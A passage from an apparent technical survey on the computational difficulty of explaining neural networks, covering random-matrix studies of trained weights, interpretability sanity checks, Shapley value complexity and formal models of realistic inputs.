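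Restricting only the inputs is not enough either, at least for the algorithms people normally use. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, gave evidence that neither restricting only the networks nor restricting only the inputs is enough. For well-behaved networks with arbitrary inputs, he used a similar linear transformation to show that learning is hard for algorithms whose results don't depend on the coordinate system, such as gradient descent on data first rescaled to have uncorrelated features. Daniely and Vardi later removed this restriction on the algorithm.

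For well-behaved inputs, Shamir considered periodic functions such as $\cos(2\pi\, w^\star \cdot x)$, where $w^\star$ is a hidden vector. A small ReLU network can closely approximate such a function on any bounded region. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and $w^\star$ is fairly long and has a random direction. At each step, gradient descent uses the data to compute a small adjustment to its current guess that would reduce the error. Shamir proved that this adjustment is almost exactly the same for every direction of $w^\star$, with differences that are exponentially small in the dimension or in the squared length of $w^\star$, whichever is smaller. The error surface is flat nearly everywhere, and any rounding or sampling noise hides the slight slope that remains. He concluded that a theory of why training succeeds must make assumptions about both the inputs and the function to be learned.

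### A learner sees examples, an explainer sees weights

These theorems are about learners, which have to reconstruct a function from examples. An explainer already has the network, so the theorems don't show that explanation is hard for random weights. Shamir notes that no hardness result can hold for one fixed function and all algorithms, because an algorithm could have that function built in and return it without looking at the data, and an explainer always has the function too.

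Hardness of learning does not imply hardness of explanation, or vice versa. Gradient descent fails to learn Shamir's periodic functions, but in the most direct network for computing one, every weight vector in the first layer points along $w^\star$, so anyone who can see the weights can read off the direction. The safe configurations of the camera building are easy to learn. A learner can start by assuming that a corridor joins every pair of cameras, then cross off a pair whenever a configuration labelled safe has both of its cameras broken. After enough examples, the remaining list predicts the labels well under any distribution of inputs. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is still NP-complete, even for someone who knows the rule perfectly.

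Part of the proof by Daniely and Vardi carries over to circuits, however. Take a network with at least as many input features as first-layer neurons, whose first-layer weight vectors are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others). Because the explainer knows these weights, the argument doesn't need a specially chosen distribution. For any Gaussian matrix $G$ of the same shape as $W$, there is an invertible $M$ with $MW = G$. Swapping $W$ for $G$ and transforming the inputs to match leaves the activity of every hidden neuron unchanged, so a set of hidden neurons reproduces the output after the swap exactly when it did before. If finding a circuit is hard because of the later layers, it therefore remains hard with a Gaussian first layer, as long as the inputs may be arbitrary.

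The argument fails for explanations that are sufficient reasons, because the transformation mixes the features. "Hold camera 2 fixed" would become a condition on a weighted combination of all the new features, which is no longer the same kind of explanation. The argument also leaves the later layers unchanged, so it does not apply to networks with Gaussian weights in every layer. It does show that a useful model would have to restrict the inputs and the weights together, for explanation as well as for learning.

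### What happens once training starts

Wu and colleagues prove their guarantees only for networks at initialisation, even with Gaussian inputs. ARC's accompanying post, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the project to a proof by induction in which random networks are the base case and the step that would extend the method through training is still missing. Cumulant propagation starts by assuming that activity is nearly Gaussian, then corrects for the lowest-order departures. In a trained network, particular higher-order departures can matter much more, and the algorithm does not identify which ones.

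The Gaussian model can itself serve as a measure of how far training moves a network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* estimates the probability that a random draw of weights would land in the region around a trained network where networks behave in much the same way. This probability falls as training proceeds, so trained networks become less and less typical of the distribution they started from. (The next section looks at measurements of the weights themselves.)

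ARC has suggested looking for a more structured distribution, one from which a trained network's weights could look like a random draw. This would be the kind of weight distribution a theory of explanation needs, though fitted to a single network. ARC doesn't expect the idea to work quite as stated. For instance, a network might begin by scrambling its own weights in a way that is practically irreversible, and the useful structure might then appear only in the scrambled version. In a personal overview of the research programme, an ARC researcher admits that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. ARC hopes to find the structure by watching it form during training.

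In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used their method to train a network. The student network, with four hidden layers of 8 neurons, was trained to imitate a random teacher network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons. At each step, they used cumulant propagation to estimate the average squared difference between the two outputs, and adjusted the student's weights to reduce the estimate. For comparison, they trained the same kind of student by ordinary gradient descent on batches of 36 random inputs, which used about as much computation per step. Both students learned to imitate the teacher to some extent, but over 256 steps the new method was slightly less efficient than the ordinary one. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins. Another possible reason is that sampling errors vary between steps and tend to cancel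 out, while the systematic error in cumulant propagation does not.

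## What has been measured about the weights that training produces?

Training replaces a network's independent starting weights with weights that depend on one another and on the data. Researchers have measured the trained weights mostly by comparing one weight matrix at a time with a random matrix of the same shape.

### The random-matrix baseline

A weight matrix stretches some directions of its input more than others. The singular value decomposition makes this precise by writing the matrix as

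$$W = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\nu_1, \dots, \nu_m)\,V^\top,$$

where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular directions, called singular vectors, and each singular value $\nu_i \ge 0$ is the factor by which $W$ stretches one of these directions. The list of singular values is the matrix's spectrum.

The singular values of a large random matrix are almost completely predictable. If an $n \times m$ matrix with $m \le n$ has independent entries with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, nearly all its singular values lie between $\sigma\sqrt n\,(1 - \sqrt{m/n})$ and $\sigma\sqrt n\,(1 + \sqrt{m/n})$, according to the Marchenko-Pastur law. The range is 0 to 2 for a 512 by 512 matrix with variance 1/512, a common starting point for training.

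Suppose training adds a pattern to this matrix in the form of a second matrix whose only non-zero singular value is $\theta$, the pattern's strength. If $\theta$ is greater than 1, one singular value of the sum lies outside the random bulk, near $\theta + 1/\theta$, so a pattern of strength 3 produces an outlier at about 3.3. If $\theta$ is below 1, no outlier appears, so training can add a weak pattern that is not visible in the spectrum. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of threshold for covariance matrices.

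### A few outliers or a heavy tail?

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons to sort small colour images into ten classes. After training, most singular values of the second hidden layer's weight matrix still fitted a slightly modified Marchenko-Pastur curve, and a few larger ones lay outside it. The gaps between neighbouring singular values had the distribution that theory predicts for random matrices. The entries of most singular vectors looked like Gaussian noise, but those of the vectors with the largest singular values did not. Tests on larger image classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG19, gave similar results. They concluded that most of each matrix is left over from its random starting values, and that a few large singular values and their vectors hold what the network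 has learned.

Failing to detect a departure from randomness is weak evidence that the weights contain nothing learned. Thamm and colleagues point out that if a network learns to imitate a random network of the same architecture perfectly, its weights look random. They also trained a network so that its weights barely moved. Its spectrum stayed almost unchanged, yet it classified 50.4% of new images correctly, compared with 55.2% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. The learned part became easier to see when they subtracted the starting weights, but those are often unavailable to someone trying to explain a finished network. In networks whose weights had moved a long way, the singular vectors with the smallest singular values also departed from randomness.

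In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Martin and Mahoney had already found a random bulk with a few outliers, but only in small or old networks. In AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network they examined, the squared singular values $\lambda = \nu^2$ had a heavy tail, with a density that falls roughly as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 3$, for example, doubling $\lambda$ divides the density by 8. Such a tail has no natural boundary between noise and signal. As they reduced the number of examples per training step from 500 to 2, the spectra of a small network changed gradually from random-like to heavy-tailed, and its accuracy on new data improved. They speculated that all large, well-optimised networks have heavy-tailed spectra.

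Thamm and colleagues checked whether the tails follow a power law. A power law would give the tail a constant slope on a logarithmic plot, but for most networks the slope was not constant. Formal tests rejected a power law in six of eight cases. VGG19 narrowly passed, but a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted it better. They concluded that the exponent $\alpha$ is a convenient summary of a spectrum rather than a real property of its tail.

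Both groups agree that trained matrices have larger singular values than random ones and that these larger values carry learned information. They disagree about whether a single exponent describes their distribution. The tests support Thamm and his co-authors on this point, though eight spectra from image classifiers are a small sample. A theorem that assumes exact power laws would not apply to most of the matrices they tested.

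Work on language models since then has mostly built on the heavy-tailed account. *Diffract* (2026), which studies how language models adapt to new subjects, gives exponents between 1.5 and 3.5 as typical of trained networks. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), researchers split the spectra of transformers (the architecture behind most language models) into ten parts and deleted one part at a time. Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values badly damaged both text prediction and reasoning. But the paper notes that an intervention on the weights need not identify the smallest circuit for any particular prompt.

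*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) shows that individual weights in trained networks are not heavy-tailed, even where the spectrum is. This rules out repairing the independent-weights model by drawing the weights from a distribution with more extreme values. The spectrum's heavy tail has to come from correlations between weights, so a realistic model cannot treat the weights as independent.

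### A theorem that assumes a heavy tail

A heavy-tailed spectrum can serve as an assumption in a proof. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, start from a statistical measure of how well a network's internal features suit its task. They show that one can calculate it, up to terms that cancel when comparing networks trained on the same data, from the last weight matrix alone. At the best setting of its one free parameter, it equals a constant plus

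$$\frac12 \log\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the } \lambda_i}{\text{geometric mean of the } \lambda_i}\right),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are again squared singular values, and lower is better. For values of 4 and 1, the two means are 2.5 and 2, so the ratio is 1.25. The measure tracked test accuracy across image classifiers and across two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen3.5. Wilson and colleagues then assume that the spectrum follows a particular heavy-tailed distribution with adjustable parameters, and prove which parameter values give the best score.

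The derivation also assumes that the network fits its training data exactly, which large language models usually don't. The assumption about the spectrum is otherwise easy to check, since anyone with the weights can compute the spectrum. But the theorem is about a network's quality, not how hard the network is to explain, which the spectrum alone doesn't determine.

### Same spectrum, different explanation

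A network with two features shows why. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 0 or 1, let the hidden units be $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW)$, and let the output be 1 when $h_1 \ge 0.9$. Compare two choices of $W$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ leaves every input as it is, and $B$ rotates it by 45 degrees. Neither changes lengths, so both matrices have singular values 1 and 1. With $A$, the first hidden unit equals $x_1$, and the output copies the first feature. With $B$, that unit equals $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$, which is 0.71 when one feature is 1 and 1.41 when both are, so the output is 1 only if both features are 1. At the input (1,1), the smallest sufficient reason contains one feature with $A$ and two with $B$.

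Reordering the weights can also change the function. Swapping the columns of $A$ keeps the spectrum and the collection of individual weights, but makes the output copy $x_2$ instead of $x_1$, so the output on the input (1,0) changes from 1 to 0.

Networks with identical spectra can also differ in computational difficulty. For the same graph, the weight matrices of the camera network and its harder clique counterpart from the first section differ only by a factor of $-1$. This factor does not change the singular values, so the two networks have the same spectrum in every layer.

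A realistic spectrum doesn't rule out networks as artificial as these, because a hard network can be part of a larger one. Suppose a much smaller camera network, with its own features, is placed beside a large network with a realistic spectrum, and the combined output is 1 only when both parts output 1. On an input where both do, the smallest sufficient reason consists of the smallest one for each part, so finding it includes finding a smallest vertex cover. Each combined layer has the singular values of both parts, so the small addition hardly changes the spectrum. Unless P equals NP, no condition that still holds after such small changes can make smallest sufficient reasons easy to find in every network that meets it.

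Measurements show that the important singular vectors of trained networks are not random, and randomising them would destroy most of what a network had learned. A weight distribution that keeps the measured singular values but draws the singular vectors at random would therefore be a poor model of trained networks, even though explanation might be easy for typical draws from it.

### Do trained networks share their important directions?

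Models of the singular vectors would be more informative, especially if different networks used the same ones. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, claim something close to this from a study of more than 1,200 models, including about 500 vision transformers, 177 GPT-2 models, 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B and 500 adapters (small additions to a model's weights that fit it to a new task) for the language model Mistral-7B. For each layer, they gathered the matrices of all models with the same architecture, subtracted the average, and looked for the directions that account for most of the remaining variation. For the Mistral adapters, 16 or fewer directions per layer were enough.

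They then replaced the weights of individual models with their projections onto the shared directions. Vision transformers not used to find the directions were 87.8% accurate after this replacement, compared with 91.3% before. Adapters performed much worse when reconstructed from the leftover directions than from the shared ones.

A common starting point could account for much of this similarity, because all 500 adapters modify the same Mistral model and the LLaMA models are fine-tuned versions of one original. Nine image classifiers that were trained independently from scratch are a better test. Their projections reached 77.9% on out-of-distribution tasks, while the originals reached 81.0%. This supports the hypothesis, but only for a few models of one architecture. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are still needed to separate the possible causes. They also prove that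 one can estimate the leading shared directions from enough models if those directions stand out clearly from the rest, but they note that this doesn't prove that networks share a small set of directions.

A proof could assume that a network's weights lie close to a known subspace, which can be checked by projecting the weights onto it. But the subspaces are specific to an architecture, and there is no rule for predicting the subspace of a larger network. Without one, the sequence of distributions over networks of increasing size that average-case tractability requires is undefined.

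Low dimension doesn't guarantee easy explanations either. When Kaushik and colleagues adapted a vision transformer within its shared subspace, they still had to set about 10,000 coefficients. A network with one hidden unit for each pair of 141 cameras can represent every possible arrangement of corridors by setting each of its 9,870 output weights to 0 or 1. So a subspace of that size is large enough to encode every vertex-cover problem on 141 vertices. A proof that explanation is tractable would need either far fewer coefficients or further restrictions on their values.

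The projection also changes the network slightly. Replacing 86 million weights with 10,000 coefficients lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 90.1% on one set of everyday images and from 98.8% to 90.1% on a set of flowers. A sufficient reason for the projected network may fail for the original, because a single exception invalidates it.

### Can a generative model supply the distribution?

Another approach is to learn the weight distribution from examples, as image generators learn from photographs. A generator that produced new, realistic networks would at least provide a samplable distribution, meaning one that a computer can draw from efficiently.

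Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, tested four such generators and found that they mostly copy. They measured how far each generated network was from the nearest network in the generator's training set, and compared this with the distances between the training networks themselves. For three of the generators, the average distances were:

| Generator | What its networks do | Training network to nearest other | Generated network to nearest training network |
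|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | Classify house numbers | 50.0 | 8.1 |
| G.pt | Classify handwritten digits | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| HyperDiffusion | Represent 3D shapes | 109.5 | 7.0 |

The generated networks also behaved much like their nearest neighbours. Adding random noise to existing networks produced equally novel ones that worked about as well or better. The fourth generator, p-diff, learned from 300 snapshots of a single training run, and its output resembled averages of those snapshots. Changing the generators' size or training them for less time didn't solve the problem.

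One obstacle is that many sets of weights compute the same function. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with the weights into and out of them, leaves the function unchanged. (The column swap in the example above changed the function because the output weights stayed where they were.) A layer of 512 neurons has $512!$ equivalent orderings. When Zeng and colleagues added just one reordered copy of each network to HyperDiffusion's training data, the model stopped producing meaningful shapes.

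These experiments used small networks, and better generators may follow. For now, a distribution of near-copies adds little to the list of networks used to build it, and explanation is trivially tractable for a finite list. Even a generator that produced new networks would be hard to use in a proof, because its distribution would be defined by the weights of another neural network, and a mathematician would first have to work out what that network does.

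### Comparing the explanations themselves

Researchers can also test whether explanations of trained networks differ measurably from explanations of random ones, without measuring the weights themselves. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) does this with sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activity using only a few active units, called latents, from a very large set. A language model then describes what each latent responds to. The description scores well if a language model can use it to recognise the words that activate the latent.

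Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For comparison, they replaced every weight matrix with independent Gaussian numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. These randomised models were useless at predicting text, but in the largest one the descriptions scored about as well as in the trained model. In the smallest models, the descriptions scored higher in the trained version. They also cite an earlier study of chess, in which Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

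A different measure did separate trained networks from randomised ones. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words and word fragments, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts, while in randomised networks they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and his co-authors therefore claim only that the usual scores fail to show anything extra that sparse autoencoders may find in trained networks.

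Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a similar conclusion by randomising the tool instead of the model. They used trained language models but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or kept them close to random. The partly random autoencoder's descriptions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained one, and its latents worked about equally well for editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). They also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variation in the data. The problem may extend to other tools. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several other methods, including some causal analyses, can also give plausible explanations of random networks.

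The scores don't test whether an explanation is sufficient or as small as possible, so they don't show that random and trained networks are equally hard to explain in the formal sense. For the same reason, high scores on trained networks are poor evidence that training makes explanation tractable.

The random models may have scored well because of their inputs. Text is itself sparse, since any particular word or topic appears only occasionally. Suppose an input has the form $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of features that are mostly close to 0 and the matrix $D$ mixes them. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $WDz$, which is the same sparse list mixed differently. An autoencoder can then find interpretable features that the network passed along from the input. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, the descriptions scored close to chance,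 even though the model kept its trained weights.

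## What is a realistic input, formally?

The inputs a network receives affect how hard its outputs are to explain and what interpretability tools find in it. A small change in which inputs count as possible can turn a trivial explanation problem into an NP-complete one.

Suppose that in the camera building from the first section, at most one camera is ever broken at a time. The output flips only when both cameras on some corridor are broken, so no possible input flips it, and the empty set is a sufficient reason for every graph. Now suppose two cameras may be broken at once. If a set $S$ contains neither camera of some corridor, those two might be the broken ones, which would flip the output. A sufficient reason must therefore be a vertex cover again, and finding the smallest is NP-complete. Choosing the set is hard even though an algorithm can check any proposed set by trying every possible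 input, of which there are only 5,051 with 100 cameras.

### Explanations restricted to realistic inputs

An ordinary sufficient reason has to hold for every setting of the free features, including settings that never occur. If someone fixes a few pixels of a handwritten digit and lets the others vary, most of the resulting images look like nothing at all, and a single one of them can disqualify the explanation. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, therefore add a context indicator $\pi$, a second classifier that outputs 1 on realistic inputs and 0 on all others. A set $S$ is a sufficient reason for $f$ at $x$ relative to $\pi$ if, for every input $z$ that agrees with $x$ on $S$,

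$$\pi(z) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(x).$$

Fewer inputs can now contradict the explanation, so the smallest sufficient reason either stays the same size or shrinks, as it did in the digit classifier that Simas studied. But it can become much harder to find.

Amir and his co-authors illustrate this with a decision tree that tells small images of 0 from images of 1. For the tree alone, an algorithm can find a sufficient reason with no superfluous pixels in polynomial time. It drops pixels one at a time, as with the cameras, and can quickly check whether the remaining pixels still fix the tree's verdict. But recognising a realistic image is harder than telling a 0 from a 1, so the indicator may have to be a neural network. The algorithm must then check whether any image that has the same remaining pixels and is accepted by this network would change the tree's verdict, and finding such a reason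 becomes NP-hard.

More generally, Amir and colleagues prove that explaining a model relative to an indicator is at least as hard as explaining the indicator itself, under mild conditions that decision diagrams, perceptrons and multi-layer perceptrons all meet. The idea of the proof is simple. Take a network $g$ that is hard to explain at an input $x$ where $g(x) = 1$. Let the indicator accept exactly the inputs on which $g$ outputs 0, and let $f$ be the trivial model that outputs 1 on $x$ and 0 everywhere else. A realistic input that changes the output of $f$ is then exactly an input that changes the output of $g$, so the two have the same sufficient reasons. (This indicator rejects $x$ itself, which is odd for an input that somebody wants explained. Adding $x$ to the accepted inputs fixes this and changes nothing else.)

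In the building example, $f$ could be a model that only reports whether all cameras work. Without an indicator, when all cameras work, the only sufficient reason for its output is the full set of cameras. But if the building's records contain only that configuration and the unsafe ones, the smallest sufficient reason is the smallest vertex cover, and the difficulty of finding it comes entirely from the data.

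With a neural network as the indicator, the results for two simple kinds of model are:

| Problem | Decision diagram alone | Decision diagram with indicator | Perceptron alone | Perceptron with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest feature changes that flip the output | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
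| Count the completions that change the output | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Finding the fewest changes that flip a perceptron's output is NP-complete even when the indicator is another perceptron. Suppose the output flips when the total weight of the changed features is at least $T$, while the indicator accepts an input only if that total is at most $T$. A realistic change that flips the output must then have a total weight of exactly $T$. Finding features whose weights add up to $T$ is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

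For multi-layer perceptrons, using a neural indicator to define realistic inputs leaves the complexity class of the explanation problem unchanged. The problem gets no harder, because one larger network can compute both the classifier and the indicator, and it gets no easier, because the indicator may accept every input. A proof that explanation is tractable on realistic inputs therefore needs a much narrower class of input models than "whatever a neural network accepts".

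An indicator also treats an input that occurs once in a million cases the same as one that occurs every day. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unrealistic inputs is itself difficult and that a trained indicator would only approximate the intended set.

### What values can a feature take?

Even the choice between discrete and continuous features can affect whether explanation is tractable. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that add up one separate function per feature and compare the total with a threshold. If each feature has a short, fixed list of possible values, finding the smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time whatever the functions are. An algorithm tries every value to find each feature's highest and lowest contribution, then proceeds as it would for a perceptron. If features can be arbitrary numbers, the problem still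 takes polynomial time when the functions are splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces), but it becomes coNP-hard when each function is a neural network, because even finding the network's highest value is hard.

Another problem, deciding whether a feature can ever affect a spline model's output, is coNP-complete for discrete features but takes polynomial time for continuous ones. With continuous features, the model's total can take every value between its minimum and maximum, so an algorithm needn't search for a particular combination that lands near the threshold. Bassan and colleagues report no such differences between discrete and continuous features for ordinary neural networks, decision trees or tree ensembles.

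### Sharing out a prediction

Probabilities enter explicitly with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features in the way that partners might divide a joint profit. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their present values and the rest vary at random. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average increase in $v$ when $i$ joins the fixed features, taken over all orders in which the $n$ features could join:

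$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The values of all features add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

Two methods are common for varying the features outside $S$. The conditional version draws them from the input distribution given the values of the features in $S$, while the interventional version draws them without regard to those values. Suppose a model outputs 1 exactly when camera 1 works, regardless of camera 2. Each camera works half the time, and both are working now. If they fail independently, both versions give camera 1 a value of 1/2 and camera 2 a value of 0. If they share a power supply, the interventional values stay the same, but the conditional version gives each camera 1/4, because camera 2 works only when camera 1 does. The conditional version thus gives a nonzero value to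 a feature that the model doesn't use. The interventional version avoids this by running the model on inputs that never occur, such as one working and one broken camera on the same supply.

For independent features the two versions coincide. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that computing the values is then as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. One direction is immediate, because subtracting all the Shapley values from the prediction leaves the average. For the other, take binary features and let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ has its present value. Choose a number $z > 0$, change each $p_i$ to $(p_i + z)/(1 + z)$, and let $\mathbb{E}_z[f]$ be the new average output. Then

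$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k v_k = (1+z)^n\,\mathbb{E}_z[f],$$

where $v_k$ is the sum of $v(S)$ over all sets of size $k$. The averages for $n+1$ choices of $z$ give $n+1$ linear equations, which determine every $v_k$. Doing this with a feature fixed at each of its two values gives that feature's Shapley value.

The average output is easy to compute for decision trees and linear regression. Computing it is #P-hard for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, even if all inputs are equally likely. It is also hard for the networks in the first section, because their average output on random binary inputs is the fraction of inputs with output 1, and counting those inputs is #P-complete.

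Dependence between features can make even trivial models hard to explain. In a naive Bayes distribution, one feature, such as a disease, influences all the others, such as symptoms, which are otherwise independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing conditional Shapley values under this distribution is NP-hard even for a model that outputs only the disease feature. This is because $v(S)$ is the probability of the disease given the symptoms in $S$, which is a sigmoid function of a sum of evidence, and the Shapley value averages it over exponentially many sets. The problem is also #P-hard for an empirical distribution, in which every example in a data set is equally likely, although computing the average output takes just one pass through the data.

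By contrast, *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for decision trees when the features form a Markov chain, in which each feature depends directly only on the one before it. Once the nearest fixed features on either side are known, the other fixed features add no information about the free features between them. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the interventional version is tractable under hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step and influences each feature. Hidden Markov models include all four distributions in the following table. Naive Bayes is the case in which the state never changes. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P equals NP.

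| Model | Version | Independent | Naive Bayes | Markov chain | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, linear regression, sums of trees | Conditional | P | hard | P | hard |
| Decision trees, linear regression, sums of trees | Interventional | P | P | P | P |
| Logistic regression | Conditional | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural networks with S-shaped activations | Either | hard | hard | hard | hard |

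For simple models, tractability depends more on whether the algorithm has to condition on the fixed features than on how realistic the distribution is. The interventional version is easy because it treats the free features as independent of the fixed ones, which also makes its inputs unrealistic. For neural networks, none of these distributions is enough to make explanation tractable.

However, all these theorems concern exact values. For any model with outputs between 0 and 1, about 3,000 random draws are enough to estimate an interventional Shapley value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Each draw requires two runs of the model. Sampling needs only examples from the input distribution, not a formula for it. The conditional version is harder to estimate because it needs examples that match the fixed features, and a data set may contain none.

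Exact Shapley values can also be computed efficiently for some restricted networks. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) considers networks whose weights and activations take only two values. Computing interventional Shapley values for these networks takes polynomial time if the width is bounded, but remains hard for networks of constant depth. An algorithm that reads the features one at a time has to keep a running total for every neuron in the first layer. With 100 features, the totals have about a million possible combinations at width 3 and about $10^{40}$ at width 20, so this approach doesn't extend to networks with thousands of neurons per layer.

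### Inputs with a few hidden causes

Theorists have also proposed formulas meant to resemble natural data, mostly to study learning. Goldt and colleagues introduced the hidden manifold model in 2020. It generates an input in two steps. First draw a short list $c$ of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, which could stand for an object's position, size and slant. Then mix them into $n$ features,

$$x = \varphi\left(\frac{Fc}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

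where $F$ is a fixed $n \times d$ matrix and $\varphi$ is a simple function applied to each entry. The correct label depends on $c$ rather than directly on $x$.

The model captures how images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. It also simplifies calculation, because with many features the total input to each hidden neuron is nearly Gaussian. Goldt and colleagues used this to derive equations for how a two-layer network learns. But a typical $F$ has no spatial arrangement, so neighbouring pixels are no more alike than distant ones, and objects have no parts.

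This model can make explanation too easy. If $\varphi$ is invertible and $F$ has no special structure, any $d$ features determine $c$, and $c$ determines the whole input. With $d = 15$ and images of 784 pixels, any 15 pixels would be a sufficient reason for any prediction, and a user would learn nothing about the network from them. Real images have some independent noise in each pixel, so a few pixels never determine all the others exactly.

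A version in which $\varphi$ keeps only the sign of each entry is more interesting. The number of possible inputs is then at most

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k},$$

which for $d = 3$ and 1,000 features is 999,002, compared with $2^{1000}$ for unrestricted binary features. An algorithm can list them all and run the network on each. A set of features is a sufficient reason if, for every listed input with a different output, it contains at least one feature on which that input differs from $x$. Picking whichever feature rules out the most remaining inputs, and repeating, gives a set at most $1 + \ln m$ times as large as the smallest, where $m$ is the number of inputs to rule out. Here the factor is at most 15. The guarantee holds for every network, whatever its weights.

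Finding the exact minimum can still be NP-hard even when the possible inputs are few enough to list, as in the example of the building with at most two broken cameras. The list also grows quickly with $d$. For $d = 15$ and 784 pixels, it has more than $10^{29}$ entries.

### Inputs built from parts

The random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta and colleagues published in 2024, generates data from a random grammar. The grammar rewrites a class label as a sequence of $s$ symbols, then rewrites each of those as $s$ lower-level symbols, and so on for $L$ levels, producing an input of $s^L$ symbols. Every symbol has $m$ equally likely rewriting rules, chosen at random when the grammar is made, and no two symbols can be rewritten as the same sequence. In this view, an image of a dog consists of a head and a body, the head consists of eyes and a muzzle, and the eyes and muzzle consist of edges.

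Unlike the hidden manifold model, this model captures how objects and sentences have parts within parts, and how many different arrangements of small parts can mean the same thing at a higher level. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks learn the classification from about $n_c m^L$ examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes, $m$ the number of rules per symbol and $L$ the number of levels. With eight classes, eight rules per symbol and three levels, that is roughly 4,000 examples. Some later versions add blank symbols, so that parts can shift slightly without changing the label. Others give the rules unequal probabilities, or train the network to predict a missing symbol instead of a class.

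If a network has learned the grammar perfectly, its smallest sufficient reasons relative to grammatical inputs are easy to find, as long as the vocabulary is small. Once some input symbols are fixed, an algorithm can work up the tree from the input and calculate which symbols are still possible at each position, because a symbol is possible exactly when one of its rules fits what is possible below it. The fixed symbols are a sufficient reason if only one class remains possible at the top.

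To find the smallest such set, the algorithm records, for each position and each set of symbols that might remain possible there, the fewest input symbols that must be fixed to leave exactly those symbols possible. It then combines these records level by level. With four symbols per level, $s = 2$ and an input of 1,024 symbols, this takes about 260,000 combinations. With 32 symbols per level, a single position would need about $2^{64}$ combinations.

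This formal input model makes an explanation problem provably easy, but the algorithm never uses the network. It explains the grammar, which explains the network only if the two agree. A real network makes some mistakes, so the grammar's sufficient reasons may fail for it. The algorithm also doesn't identify which neurons produce the output, so it doesn't help with circuits. It requires the grammar as input, and nobody has one for photographs or text. Real sentences also have trees of different shapes, and people choose words to fit what came earlier and what is true, while the basic model expands each symbol independently of the others.

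### Why text has no formula

Researchers have trillions of words of text but no agreed formula for the probability of a passage. Even a complete grammar would only determine which sentences are allowed. How often people write a given sentence depends on what they know, what they want and what has just happened, so an accurate formula would have to describe much of the world as well as the language. The probabilities also depend on who collected the text and when, and there may be no single correct distribution to approximate.

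Using the corpus as the distribution doesn't solve this. Almost every twenty-word passage occurs only once, so fixing a few words often leaves a single matching example, and its continuation appears certain. The usual remedy is a language model, which assigns a probability to every continuation. But then another neural network defines the distribution, which is the same drawback a learned generator of weights has. If that network also determines which inputs count as realistic, the result of Amir and colleagues applies, and explaining even a simple classifier can be as hard as explaining the language model.

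### Circuits depend on the examples used to find them

Circuit researchers usually collect a sample of inputs on which a network shows some behaviour, then look for a circuit that reproduces the network's output on most of them. This differs from both problems in the first section, where a circuit has to work on one input or on every possible input. Using a sample also makes the choice of examples part of the problem instance.

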